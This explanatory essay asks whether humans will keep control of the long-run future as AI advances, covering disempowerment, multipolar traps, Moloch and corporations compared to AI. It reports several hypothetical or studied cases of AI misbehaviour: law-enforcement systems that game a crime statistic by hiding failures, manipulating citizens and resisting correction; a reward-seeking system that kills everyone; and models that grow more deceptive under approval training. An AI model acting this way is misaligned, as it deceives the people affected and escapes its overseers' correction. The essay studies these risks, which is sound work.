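# Whether humans will keep control of the long-run future

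## What it means for humans to run the future

Human control of the long-run future is people's ability to choose, through some working process, among the ways civilisation could go over the coming centuries, and to revise that choice later. Artificial intelligence (AI) has raised the question of whether people will keep this ability, because it can take over work and decisions that only humans could handle until recently. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about how likely people are to lose control, how quickly, and to whom or what. They also disagree, often without noticing, about what losing control would mean.

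In the best-known scenario, AI systems abruptly seize power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on the decisions that very rapid AI progress would force on civilisation, lists takeover alongside other dangers. Power could concentrate in totalitarian states or a few antisocial individuals, or people could cede control to AI systems, deliberately or gradually. Present trends point most directly to gradual ceding of control, which is also the hardest to recognise because no one seizes power at any stage. It is therefore useful to define the terms first.

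### Control of what?

Most writing on "loss of control" is about AI systems that their operators can no longer restrain. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines control as people's ability to "set and get goals", which means picking goals that they could plausibly reach and that would not come about anyway, and then reaching them reliably. Humanity does not control the sunrise, since the sun would rise regardless, and nobody controls a fair lottery, since nobody can reliably win it. Control in this sense requires that people can set and change their goals, that they have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, that they have enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, and that the systems they rely on work towards the same ends as they do. Asking whether "we" are in control therefore makes little sense without specifying who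 is meant and at what level.

For an individual, control means power over one's own life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) tries to measure how AI assistants affect that power. It counts a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince them that the forest is scrubland, nudge them into putting economic needs above wildlife when that isn't their own judgment, or draft a public comment that misstates their view. In 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude, the most common severe problem was potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. The study mostly measured potential for harm,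 because a chat log rarely shows what the person did next. Perhaps more worryingly, in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average.

People can run their own lives without having a say in where society goes, and vice versa. A contented, well-informed hermit runs his own life but has no influence on civilisation. A conscript in a war he voted for has helped to steer his country but has very little say over his own week.

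Chin and colleagues use the ozone layer as an example of collective steering. Scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons, a family of industrial gases, were thinning it. Governments agreed to ban the gases, the bans worked, and the layer is slowly recovering. Humanity has no central authority and no explicit list of goals, which is why its steering is so patchy, but the ozone case shows that it can steer. The case was favourable, though, because it involved one family of chemicals and a harm that instruments could measure.

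To control the future, humans must be able to change its direction more than once, which is why the definition of control at the start includes the power to revise. Suppose the ancient Greeks had built the machines that run the future and given them Greek values as their final goal. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, think this would have been a tragedy, because people have made moral progress since then, such as prohibiting slavery. The Greeks would have set the direction they wanted, but neither they nor anyone after them could have corrected it. This is usually called lock-in, in which some feature of civilisation stays fixed for a very long time and nobody can practically undo it.

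### Which humans?

"Humans" can mean everyone, or at least a broad public with some share in decisions, but it can also mean whichever humans happen to rule. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, includes the argument that people who agree well enough about good outcomes today might, given far more power, choose futures that the rest would find catastrophic. AI could give some of them that power. The list also includes two replies. Human values may turn out to be fairly similar after enough reflection, and the argument applies to anything that empowers people, not just AI. Neither reply offers much reassurance if a ruler commands an obedient AI army, because a human would then be running the future while billions of others had no say in it.

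"Humans" can also mean whoever descends from us, including machines. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that older generations usually want to control the values of younger ones but fail because they die. The roboticist Hans Moravec suggested that we think of future robots as our "mind children". Muehlhauser and Bostrom cite both ideas but find them unconvincing. They object that a family in which the children kill and eat their parents is not a happy one, and that even someone willing to step aside would have to work hard to make sure the successors did something more worthwhile than calculating the digits of pi.

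Hanson's comparison still has some force. Values drift over generations without anyone choosing the change, and few people regard the gap between their values and those of 1700 as a loss of human control. But each human generation inherits the same kind of body, the same basic needs and most of a culture, while a machine might inherit none of these. Under the definition at the start, machine successors are not people, and decisions made on one man's whim barely qualify as a working process.

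### Ways of losing it

Disempowerment is a loss of people's ability to command resources or influence outcomes. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) splits it into three forms, starting from an old distinction in the philosophy of power between power *over* people, which is the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not, and power *to* do things, which is the capacity to act. A basketball coach has power over the team, but it would be odd to call the players disempowered if they consent and the coach uses that power for their good.

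Bales calls illegitimate power over people domination. An AI system that forced people to work for it would dominate them. Incapacitation is the loss of the power to build a decent life, with food, shelter, friends and something worth doing. An AI system with insatiable goals could cause this without coercion, just by taking the resources that people live on. Disenfranchisement is the loss of influence over the shape of civilisation. This would happen if, for example, humanity kept most of Earth and flourished there while AI systems took the rest of the Milky Way and built a civilisation in which people had no say.

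Nobody in the Milky Way example has to suffer, and Bales leaves it somewhat open whether the word "disempowerment" fits. But disenfranchisement is the form that matters most for who runs the long-run future, and it could happen while people were rich, safe and free in their daily lives. His definition counts influence through "the dictatorial whims of a single human" as human influence, so a tyrant does not disenfranchise humanity, no matter how many people he disempowers.

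People do not necessarily lose power when AI systems gain it. One party can dominate only if another is dominated, but everyone's power to do things can grow at once. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gets rich, and everyone else gets healthier. The standard arguments that AI systems will seek power concern power to do things, so they don't show that people will lose power without further premises. Bales argues that radical disempowerment becomes plausible mainly if some AI systems have goals that span vast scales and long periods, if people cannot keep those goals compatible with human flourishing, and if force serves the systems better than trade. He finds the existing arguments for such premises speculative and is sceptical of takeover.

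But his subject is takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power. He mentions that many systems with modest goals might together produce the same result without any of them aiming at it, but sets this aside as too complex to model there. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) takes up a closely related possibility, in which people gradually lose power as AI replaces them in many small steps that each make sense locally.

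*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people influence them explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting, and buying from companies they approve of. It attributes more of the effect to implicit influence. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, so both have reason to keep people alive, educated and more or less cooperative, whatever their leaders would prefer. Soldiers who might refuse an order restrain even a dictator. If AI systems did the work, this implicit influence would weaken, and so would much of the explicit kind, because workers have little leverage in a strike if nobody needs their labor.

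Kulveit and colleagues say implicit influence is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen it absent. This is a fair explanation of why people overlook it, but it also means that nobody has a clean test of how much effect implicit influence has.

Losses of influence also differ in depth. In *relative* disempowerment, people stay well off, possibly better off than ever, but have less and less influence. Pay for human work shrinks towards nothing as a share of the economy, and people live on dividends or state payments while AI systems make a growing share of the economic decisions. Elections continue, and the winners ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to word them. In *absolute* disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, or people live under rules too intricate for any human to follow, in a state that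 doesn't need them. In Bales's terms, relative disempowerment is roughly disenfranchisement alone, and absolute disempowerment adds incapacitation. Kulveit and colleagues regard even the relative kind as an enormous loss, though a reader who cares mainly about living standards may disagree.

A loss of control need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats permanence as a separate condition. Surviving people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and every realistic means of ever getting it back. Delegation, dependence or a temporary interruption of control is not enough by itself. The payments company Klarna, a case that Chin and colleagues discuss, delegated a great deal to AI and could still reverse course. Klarna reported that an AI system was doing the work of 700 customer-service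 agents, but service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive promised to rehire staff.

Two quantities express the difference. Sienicki and Sienicki write H, a number between 0 and 1, for how much effective influence people have at a given time. They write Q for the probability that people avoid permanent loss of influence, given some hazardous process F, so that

P(permanent loss | F) = 1 − Q.

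An occupied country with an army in exile has a low H but may have a fairly high Q. A comfortable country may seem to have an adequate H while its Q falls, because its last competent officials have retired and nobody knows how to replace the systems it runs on. There is no scale for measuring either quantity, so the symbols serve only to separate two questions that people confuse.

This strict definition is useful because anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain why recovery would stay out of reach. A long period without recovery doesn't prove it. But the definition depends mostly on what counts as "realistic", and people could still be arguing about whether a remedy was realistic long after it had stopped being so.

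### The basic argument

With these terms in place, the case for expecting a loss of control is short. AI Impacts give it in four steps, under the name "loss of control via inferiority":

1. AI systems become much better than people at making decisions.
2. Most decisions therefore go to AI systems.
3. Once AI systems make most decisions, people lose control of the future.
4. A future outside human control probably goes badly for people.

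A longer version, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, restricts the second step to decisions where competence matters. It adds that AI systems could also take over decisions that nobody gave them, by manipulating the situation. It also uses "better" to mean cheaper or faster as well as wiser. This makes the argument's conditions easier to meet than they look, because a mediocre decision-maker that costs almost nothing may be enough.

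*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) uses one example for all four steps. A government hands law enforcement to AI systems trained to minimise reported crime. Reported crime falls, the government spends less on training human officers, and soon any proposal to go back looks unaffordable. But reported crime can fall when actual crime doesn't, and as the systems grow more capable they keep the figure down by hiding failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. Eventually they resist correction, since it would push the figure up again. The example illustrates the steps well, but it is weak evidence that they would happen, because it depends on systems that pursue a bad proxy and assumes that nobody checks the figure against, say, hospital admissions while checking is still possible.

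Each step can fail independently. People may keep some decisions for reasons other than competence; courts, for example, don't choose jurors for their expertise. AI Impacts challenges the third step by noting that people already own software far superior to themselves, which makes many "decisions" in carrying out their wishes, and that this has not generally disempowered them. Companies are also more competent than individuals, who cope by keeping track of which ones to trust and making them compete. The fourth step assumes that whatever replaces human control would do worse by human standards, which depends on what the AI systems value. AI Impacts cites median estimates of roughly 0.4% to 5% from several expert groups for extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, which suggest that most of those experts expect at least one step to fail. The following sections test each step in turn.

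### From Turing to Christiano

As early as 1951, in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme The '51 Society, Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Muehlhauser and Bostrom quote this remark and give reasons why the change might be sudden. Cheap computing power could accumulate before anyone works out the software for general intelligence, so that AI systems would outnumber people almost as soon as they existed. An AI system skilled at designing AI systems could also improve itself repeatedly, with each improvement helping it make the next.

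In *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, posted on the blog Rational Altruist on August 23, 2014, Christiano lists much faster growth, a steep fall in human wages, and a future that human values no longer shape alone. He thinks none of these is likely to arrive suddenly.

The third impact in *Three impacts of machine intelligence* rests on the claim that human preferences push the world persistently in one direction. Many other things affect what the world will look like in fifty years, including asteroids, tectonic plates and bottles in landfills, but most of them push in no particular direction. So if people survive, the world should end up looking roughly how they want it to. (Chin and colleagues mention the objection that people never had control and so cannot lose it.) Automation could introduce rivals to human preferences. Today it would be surprising if PepsiCo controlled 30% of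 all resources in pursuit of a corporate mission that no human cared about, because PepsiCo consists of people who are legally bound to serve other people. An enterprise managed by machines would lack that safeguard. People also could not supervise everything. The paper asks readers to imagine a minority of 7 billion humans managing the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, and then 70 trillion. AI systems that people left alone would outnumber and outperform those they managed closely.

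This part of the post already contains most of the four-step argument, and AI Impacts quote it in support. The post is more cautious, however. It calls the third impact speculative and says that machines might share human values or have other worthwhile ones. It also says that coordination could prevent this impact more easily than the others, because regulating it would require less sacrifice than holding back growth or automation.

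### What "current trends" takes for granted

If coordination could prevent humans from losing control, forecasters need to state whether they assume it will happen. "If current trends continue" means that AI keeps getting more capable and cheaper, people and organisations keep handing it more decisions, firms and states keep competing, and no binding global agreement restrains them.

Training a human expert takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power, so each improvement in AI spreads quickly. Kulveit and colleagues expect a company that insists on strict human oversight to lose ground to one that does not, and a state that relies on human officials and soldiers to fall behind its rivals. They also expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that AI seems about to replace, well before it does, which makes the switch to AI harder to reverse.

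None of this is inevitable. Klarna reversed its decision, and governments banned the gases that were thinning the ozone layer. Chin and colleagues add that the "AI race" between states may be partly rhetoric, and that the companies selling AI may have hyped the threats that seem to justify it. A pessimistic answer to the question assumes that rivalry continues, so a treaty that held would remove that assumption without refuting the answer. Of the four assumptions, though, rivalry does the most to keep the others true. A government or company that wants to slow down, and sees where things are heading, may still judge that it is too risky to do so before its rivals.

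## How competition produces outcomes that nobody chose

A government or company is in a multipolar trap when it wants to slow down but doesn't dare do so before its rivals. In such a trap, each competitor gains by giving something up, so all of them give it up and all end up worse off. These traps explain how people making sensible decisions can produce an outcome that none of them would have chosen. They are also the main support for a more radical claim, that society already serves ends nobody controls. If that is true, people may have less control to lose than they think.

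### A trap with numbers

Suppose two firms use AI to decide on loan applications and pay people to review the decisions. Each earns 10. Review is slow and expensive, so a firm that drops it can undercut its rival and earn 14, leaving the rival with 4. If both drop it, neither has an advantage, bad loans pile up, and each earns 7. In the table, firm A's earnings come first.

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
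|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| **A drops review** | 14, 4 | 7, 7 |

Firm A earns more by dropping review, whatever B does. If B keeps review, A earns 14 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If B drops review, A earns 7 by dropping it and 4 by keeping it. B faces the same choice, so both firms drop review and earn 7 each, when they could have earned 10 each by keeping it. This outcome doesn't require anyone at either firm to be greedy or short-sighted. A's managers may understand the whole table and dislike the outcome, but keeping review while B drops it would cost them 3 and wouldn't make B restore its own.

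Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is easier to escape than it looks. If a regulator fines any firm that drops review, and the fine is more than 4, keeping review pays better whatever the rival does. Repetition can work even without a regulator. Suppose the firms face the same choice every year, and each keeps review until the other drops it, then drops it for good. Let d be the value a firm puts on a unit of next year's earnings, compared with a unit of this year's. Keeping review brings in 10 every year, which is worth 10/(1 − d) in total. Cheating brings in 14 once and 7 every year after that, which is worth 14 + 7d/(1 − d). Keeping review is at least as good when

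10 ≥ 14(1 − d) + 7d, or d ≥ 4/7.

So the firms can keep cooperating if next year's money is worth at least 57% of this year's to them, which is true of most firms. But the calculation assumes that each firm can see what the other is doing, that neither expects a final round, and that one year of cheating brings no lasting advantage. If the cheating firm uses its extra earnings to buy its rival, for example, the rival cannot retaliate.

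The table also includes only the firms' earnings. Two shops in a price war are in the same trap, but their customers benefit from the lower prices. Whether a trap harms people in general depends on what the competitors give up and who was benefiting from it.

### Alexander's Moloch

The best-known account of these traps is *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Moloch is an ancient god whose worshippers sacrificed children in return for victory. Alexander takes the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses it for systems that everyone inside them dislikes but nobody can stop.

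"Meditations on Moloch", an essay by Scott Alexander, gives fourteen examples of competition producing outcomes that nobody chose. In ten of them, competition is so fierce that anyone who refuses to sacrifice something they value in order to compete loses out entirely. For example, rats on a crowded island might start out making art. One group gives up art to spend more time looking for food, more of its young survive, and after enough generations no rat makes art. Similarly, clothing manufacturers that pay better wages lose their customers to those that don't, and countries buy missiles because their neighbours have bought some. In the other four examples, which are education, science, corporate subsidies and the US Congress, competition is milder and mostly wastes effort. Scientists would do better work if they all adopted stricter statistics, but a scientist who does so alone has fewer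 striking results to publish.

If this were the whole story, everyone would already be living at subsistence level. Alexander thinks four things have prevented that:

- **Spare resources.** When there is plenty to go round, people can afford art, philosophy and other things that don't help them compete.
- **Physical limits.** Even a cruel slave-owner gets more work out of people who have eaten and slept.
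- **The link between profit and usefulness.** Companies make money partly by pleasing customers, and politicians win elections partly by pleasing voters.
- **Coordination.** People agree on rules and punish those who break them, through governments but also through guilds, religions and friendships.

He expects technology to weaken all four. Machines don't need to eat or sleep, and digital beings that can copy themselves quickly could use up any surplus. He illustrates the link between profit and usefulness with an Ethiopian coffee plantation, which has to please American coffee drinkers and attract Ethiopian pickers. Then someone discovers a pesticide that raises yields but, unknown to the drinkers, makes them ill. Or a baby boom leaves five applicants for every job, or someone invents a robot that picks coffee. In each case the plantation no longer has to satisfy either the drinkers or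 the pickers, and it will lose out to its rivals if it keeps trying to satisfy that group.

Alexander accepts that technology also helps people coordinate, since they can find each other and organise online. But it produces things like untraceable markets, which no authority can regulate. And a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would be too powerful for agreements among people to restrain. He therefore thinks the only lasting solution is to put a superintelligence that shares human values in charge of everything.

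*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested something close to the coffee argument on language models. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Another model played an audience of twenty people with different personalities, who chose between two versions of each text, and El and Zou trained the writers on the winning versions. They then used a separate model to check for deception, populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour. These became more common in nine out of ten comparisons, even though the writers had instructions to stay truthful. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, for example, rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original's in 520 of 925 cases.

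Most of the other changes were smaller, and some results don't fit a simple trade of honesty for success. Llama's posts became more popular while their disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Under one training method, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, yet the pitches won almost no extra sales. The experiment shows that selecting for approval can erode honesty without anyone intending it, but not that honest competitors go out of business, which a real trap also requires.

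### Why most traps don't close

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, goes through Alexander's list and finds that the predicted disasters mostly haven't happened. Poisons don't keep turning up in coffee. Most employers pay more than the minimum wage, and most people die of something other than cancer. The United States has spent years complaining that its allies spend too little on their armies. (That last example has aged badly, since NATO's members agreed in 2025 to aim for 5% of GDP on defence and related spending by 2035.)

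His follow-up post, *Perfect Competition*, offers the explanation that competition must be imperfect, because perfect competition would destroy everything of value except what competitors compete on, and plenty of value remains. This is plausible, because perfect competition requires identical products, free entry, full information and other conditions that real markets lack. But the premise that perfect competition would destroy all other value is too strong, even in textbook economics. Perfect competition eliminates economic profit, which is whatever owners earn beyond what they could have earned elsewhere, but customers can still gain a great deal.

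A reply on the blog Nintil objects that Alexander treats several different problems as one. In a dollar auction, people overpay for a banknote because the runner-up also has to pay, but everyone stops bidding once someone explains the rules. Cancer cells don't make decisions. In ordinary life, people mostly deal with the same partners repeatedly, which favours cooperation, and even real prisoners often cooperate when researchers put them in a prisoner's dilemma. The reply also cites studies that found no race to the bottom in pollution control, although it accepts some evidence of one in labour law.

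The Nintil essay's most useful argument responds to an example of Alexander's, in which 1,000 fish farms share a lake. Each farm would make $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1, so nobody makes any profit. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm installs one, each makes $700. An owner who then switches his filter off makes $999, while the others drop to $699 and soon switch theirs off too. Alexander concludes that the owners need a government. The Nintil essay proposes a contract that takes effect only if all 1,000 owners sign, with a court to fine anyone who breaks it. An owner can no longer free-ride by refusing to sign, because the contract then fails and he makes $0 instead of $700.

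Any of the 1,000 owners can refuse to sign the contract until the others pay him. The essay recognises this and leaves a court to decide whether he had a right to pollute in the first place. The solution therefore depends heavily on a court. Two lenders in the same country have one, but rival states have no court that can compel them, so the contract is a poor model for an arms race.

Both critics also make a large concession. Mowshowitz accepts that the usual defences won't be enough against AI with general human-level abilities or any other very powerful optimiser. The Nintil essay does not solve the problems posed by software copies of human minds that multiply freely or by a superintelligence with bad goals. So the disagreement is mostly about the present, where the critics have the better case. But all their evidence comes from a world in which companies need human customers and staff,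 and Alexander expects technology to remove that need.

### Nobody chose farming

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argues that, in a fairly strong sense, humanity has never controlled its future. Nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, that states would grow, that slavery would become common or that social hierarchies would become more rigid. Nobody chose industrial society either, or really understood it as it arrived. He thinks no generation can choose the future while competition is strong or culture drifts at random, although a few groups, such as the early Christians, have had a lasting influence.

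One respondent countered that culture can matter a lot, since vegetarianism has been far more common in India than in China for centuries. Garfinkel agreed but thought that technology and economics matter more over long periods. His intuition is that without technological and economic change, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed from the average society of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it did.

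Farming is his strongest example. It began independently at least six times, even though early farmers often got fewer calories for their effort than foragers. *Spread of the cycles* (Lenton and Scheffer, 2024) explains this with population density. Each extra forager on the same land finds less food, whereas early farmers could clear more land and keep getting roughly the same return for their work. Once a region was crowded enough, it made sense to grow some food while still foraging. At this stage people could go back to foraging alone, and some did. But settled families could have more children, the children could help in the fields, and farmland fed more people than wild land. Once there were more people than wild food could support, they could no longer go back.

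People probably never faced a single decision about whether to take up farming. *The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering* describes the likely path from wild grasses to domesticated cereals as a series of small steps, each of which gave people slightly more control over their food. Together, these steps left people unable to live any other way.

Some evidence also suggests that farming was bad for farmers. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review that found declining height in 14 analyses of populations across several continents, although in some regions height held steady or rose. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, studied 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and found stunted growth followed by 6,000 years of gradual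 recovery. Height is a crude measure of wellbeing, however. Early farmers around the central Mediterranean were small while their population was increasing, and *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* suggests that their bodies may have put less energy into growth and more into having children. This weakens the case that they were miserable but fits the competitive explanation well, because a way of life that produces more people can spread whether or not those people are better off.

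Farming worked out in the end, as Mowshowitz remarks, but it took 6,000 years, or about 240 generations. The Nintil essay attributes the damage partly to ignorance about diet. Better knowledge might well have made farmers taller, but it would not have allowed people in a crowded valley to go back to foraging.

Early farmers could at first reverse their choices. But they could not foresee where those choices would lead, or decide on a direction together, so Garfinkel is right that they had almost no control over the long run.

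### Unplanned and unwanted

An outcome can be unplanned without being contrary to what people want. Nobody chose the English language, for example, and few people feel trapped by it. The economist Friedrich Hayek spent much of his career on this point. He took the idea from the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Ferguson, who, as Barry (1982) recounts, described many social structures as "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design".

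Prices were Hayek's favourite example. Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin. The price rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without knowing which happened. Hayek thought no planner could do this as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* explains that he didn't think a faster computer would help, because much of the necessary information doesn't exist until buyers and sellers create it by trading.

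In *Kinds of Order in Society* (reprinted 1981), Hayek compares a society to a crystal. A chemist can create the conditions in which a crystal forms but can't put each molecule in place. Similarly, people can shape the general character of a complex society through its laws but can't determine the details. On this view, people can have real control over the future without anyone steering it from day to day, as long as they can still change the laws.

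Hayek did not think that unplanned order was automatically good. If everyone simply tries to earn more, some kind of order will emerge, but it may not benefit people. A beneficial order also requires morals and laws. Some of these rules, like the one the fish farmers need, have to be enforced because each person would gain by breaking them.

One way to tell the two kinds of outcome apart is to ask whether the people involved would switch if they could all do it at once. English speakers wouldn't, but the fish farmers would all turn on their filters. The test is harder to apply over long periods because the outcome affects who is there to answer. Most people alive today wouldn't give up farming, for example, but most of them exist only because of it.

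### When people did choose

People have sometimes changed direction on purpose, even when it hurt them or their rivals stood to gain. The abolition of slavery is the most impressive example if slavery was still profitable, which historians have disputed. Alexander follows a historian who thought that slavery in the American South was probably inefficient and survived partly because officials protected it. The Nintil essay sides with Robert Fogel, who found that it was efficient, and points out that people can stop doing something profitable because they think it is wrong.

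Britain's Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, while British sugar colonies were competing with those of other empires. In 1833 it passed a law to end slavery in most of the empire and pay slave owners £20 million in compensation. Britain also used its navy and treaties to push other countries to give up the trade, which reduced the advantage they could gain by continuing it. The 1833 law came almost half a century after the main British abolition campaign was founded, and the United States ended slavery only after a civil war.

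The Montreal Protocol of 1987 worked partly because it restricted trade in ozone-damaging gases with countries that stayed outside the treaty. Like the fine on firms that drop human review, this left a country with little to gain from letting others make the sacrifice. It also helped that relatively few companies made the gases and that substitutes were being developed.

The record on nuclear weapons is more mixed, because governments have limited the arms race but haven't ended it. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected it. The world's arsenals grew to around 70,000 warheads by the mid-1980s, then shrank to around 12,000, partly because of treaties with inspections. Nine states still have nuclear weapons.

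These cases show that people can sometimes control where competition leads. But slave ships, chemical plants and missile silos are hard to hide, so governments could often tell who was cheating. It is much harder for outsiders to tell whether a bank's staff really review its AI system's decisions or just approve them, and efforts to slow AI today face a similar difficulty.

### What there is to lose

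If people have only ever had patchy control, "losing control of the future" needs a more precise meaning, and Garfinkel suggests three. After a failure with AI, even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives and the world around them. Future people might be unusually dissatisfied with their world. Or humanity might miss a rare chance to take control for the first time, by coordinating well enough to choose a direction and lock it in.

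Any of Garfinkel's three outcomes can happen without the others. He points out that the people in the film *The Matrix*, who live in a simulation run by machines, may have no less control over the long-run future than hunter-gatherers had, but they have far less control over their own lives. People could also be content in a future that they had no part in choosing. The Baruch Plan failed because of politics, and the design of the bomb had little to do with it. A similar failure to coordinate over AI could bring about any of the three outcomes, even if every AI system did roughly what its user wanted.

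One reply to Garfinkel was that people can lose the *potential* to control their future even if they have never actually controlled it. This is a good reply, as abolition helps show. In 1750 no government or movement could end slavery across the Atlantic world, but people could build movements, change laws and pressure other states, and over the next 140 years they did. If they had lost that capacity in 1750, hardly anything would have looked different at the time. This potential is close to Sienicki and Sienicki's Q, the chance of avoiding a permanent loss.

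Another respondent went further, arguing that AI will take control whatever people do, so shaping this transition is humanity's only chance to decide where things go. That would raise the stakes considerably, but history offers little support for either claim. Farming locked people into a way of life, yet their descendants were still able to abolish slavery and protect the ozone layer.

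## Whether corporations and technologies already pursue ends of their own

Competition can lead to an outcome that neither the people involved nor anything else chose. Some writers make the stronger claim that society already serves purposes that its corporations or technologies have of their own. If they are right, humanity has already lost control of the future, so AI systems can't take it from humanity.

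Corporations and technologies don't have minds, so the claim that they pursue ends of their own needs a meaning that doesn't depend on minds. Suppose a company gradually replaces all its staff with people of different tastes and opinions. If it keeps doing the same things, including things most of its staff would rather it didn't do, it has an end of its own in a useful sense.

### Very old, very slow AIs

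*The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, a 2013 post by Tim Maly on the blog Quiet Babylon, starts from a thought experiment about AI. Some designers want a system that helps people. They can't define helping, so they press a button whenever the system gives a good answer, and they build it to seek button presses. It behaves well as long as good answers are the best way to get presses. Once it is powerful enough, it kills everyone and builds a machine that presses the button faster.

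Maly thinks profit works in much the same way. He argues that for a long time companies made money mainly by inventing things and improving their customers' lives, so profit stayed close to human good. Then they became powerful enough to reshape the world instead. His main evidence is that the American left and right agree that money has corrupted politics, yet neither seems able to do much about it. That evidence is thin, and Maly says he put the argument together quickly. He adds that the history of racism and colonialism makes it hard to say how much good the pursuit of profit ever did.

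The science fiction writer Charles Stross gave a fuller version in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Germany in December 2017. He calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". Each has an overt goal, such as making cars or selling life insurance, but all share the implicit goal of bringing in revenue. A company that fails at this goes bust, or a bigger one buys it. Stross compares a company's staff to the cells in a body, because they can be replaced. A chief executive can bend the company to his own wishes for a while, but the board can remove him too, as the film producer Harvey Weinstein's board had recently done.

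Companies usually make money by pursuing their overt goal, but Stross argues that they sometimes change their surroundings so that the money comes in anyway. Cars need filling stations, pipelines, wide roads and laws against jaywalking, and they do best in sprawling suburbs, where buses and trams do badly. Car companies therefore lobby for all of this. Regulators are supposed to restrain them, but the people who understand an industry well enough to regulate it have mostly worked in it. Regulators are also slow. The European Union began requiring websites to warn visitors about tracking cookies in 2011, about fifteen years after the rule would have been useful. Uber had existed for eight years before the EU's highest court ruled that it was a transport company.

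Stross notes that a typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, lasted about 60 years in the 1950s and lasts less than 20 now. This counts against his argument, because companies that short-lived are unlikely to steer the long-run future. The pressure to make money lasts much longer, since it also falls on the companies that replace them, but it comes from the market rather than from the companies themselves. This part of the argument is therefore about multipolar traps, with corporations as the competitors.

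In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) compares corporations to AI in terms of "insight", the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea. An AI that covers the Earth in strawberry fields because someone told it to pick strawberries lacks insight, and Chiang thinks corporations lack it too. He concedes that corporations are run by people, who presumably have insight. But he argues that capitalism doesn't reward them for using it, and teaches them to replace their own judgment of what is good with the market's.

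Chiang concludes that the real danger is the companies rather than the AI. Haggstrom (2018) rightly calls this a non sequitur. Scott Alexander, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), compares the argument to noticing that fusion power plants would resemble stars and deducing that nobody will ever build one. Alexander accepts that companies resemble the feared AI. Everyone who works at Facebook knows that people enjoy seeing their friends in person, for example, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. If the resemblance is close, it is a reason to worry about both companies and AI.

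### What companies can't do

The most careful reply is Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, which compares companies with very capable AI systems one ability at a time.

Companies beat individuals at some kinds of thinking. The best airliner that Boeing can design is far better than anything one of its engineers could design alone. But this works only when people can divide the task among themselves. Ten people can't have one person's thought in a tenth of the time, so a company thinks no faster than its staff. It also can't combine their talents on a problem that needs a single good mind. A company the size of Microsoft could have entered its best player in a Go tournament in 2010, but the rest of the staff wouldn't have made that player much stronger. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game of chess against tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves, and he won.

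Arbital argues that business strategy is more like Go than like designing airliners. Companies usually plan worse than their cleverest employee, and often seem to plan worse than their chief executive would alone. Outsiders can often see a better strategy than the one a company is following.

A company also can't redesign the human brains that do its thinking. Very few companies try even simple improvements, such as an internal market where staff bet on whether a project will finish on time. Arbital suspects that the results would embarrass managers. Companies that do try to reform how they think tend to end up with more bureaucracy.

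Finally, companies are made up of people who can refuse to pursue the company's goals. An executive may pass up a profitable crime because he would be the one to go to prison. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, much of the benefit would go to people other than those who took the risk. Even people willing to work for a tobacco company might refuse to carry out a plan that would kill everyone, including themselves, such as turning all humans into paperclips, the standard example of what an AI with a badly chosen goal might do.

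The points about speed, planning and redesign are convincing, but refusal is a weaker safeguard than Arbital suggests. Tobacco staff would surely have refused to die for the company, but they kept selling cigarettes for decades after the industry's own scientists had linked smoking to cancer. Someone who refuses alone usually loses the job to someone who won't refuse. Refusal restrains a company when many people refuse together, or when the law protects those who do.

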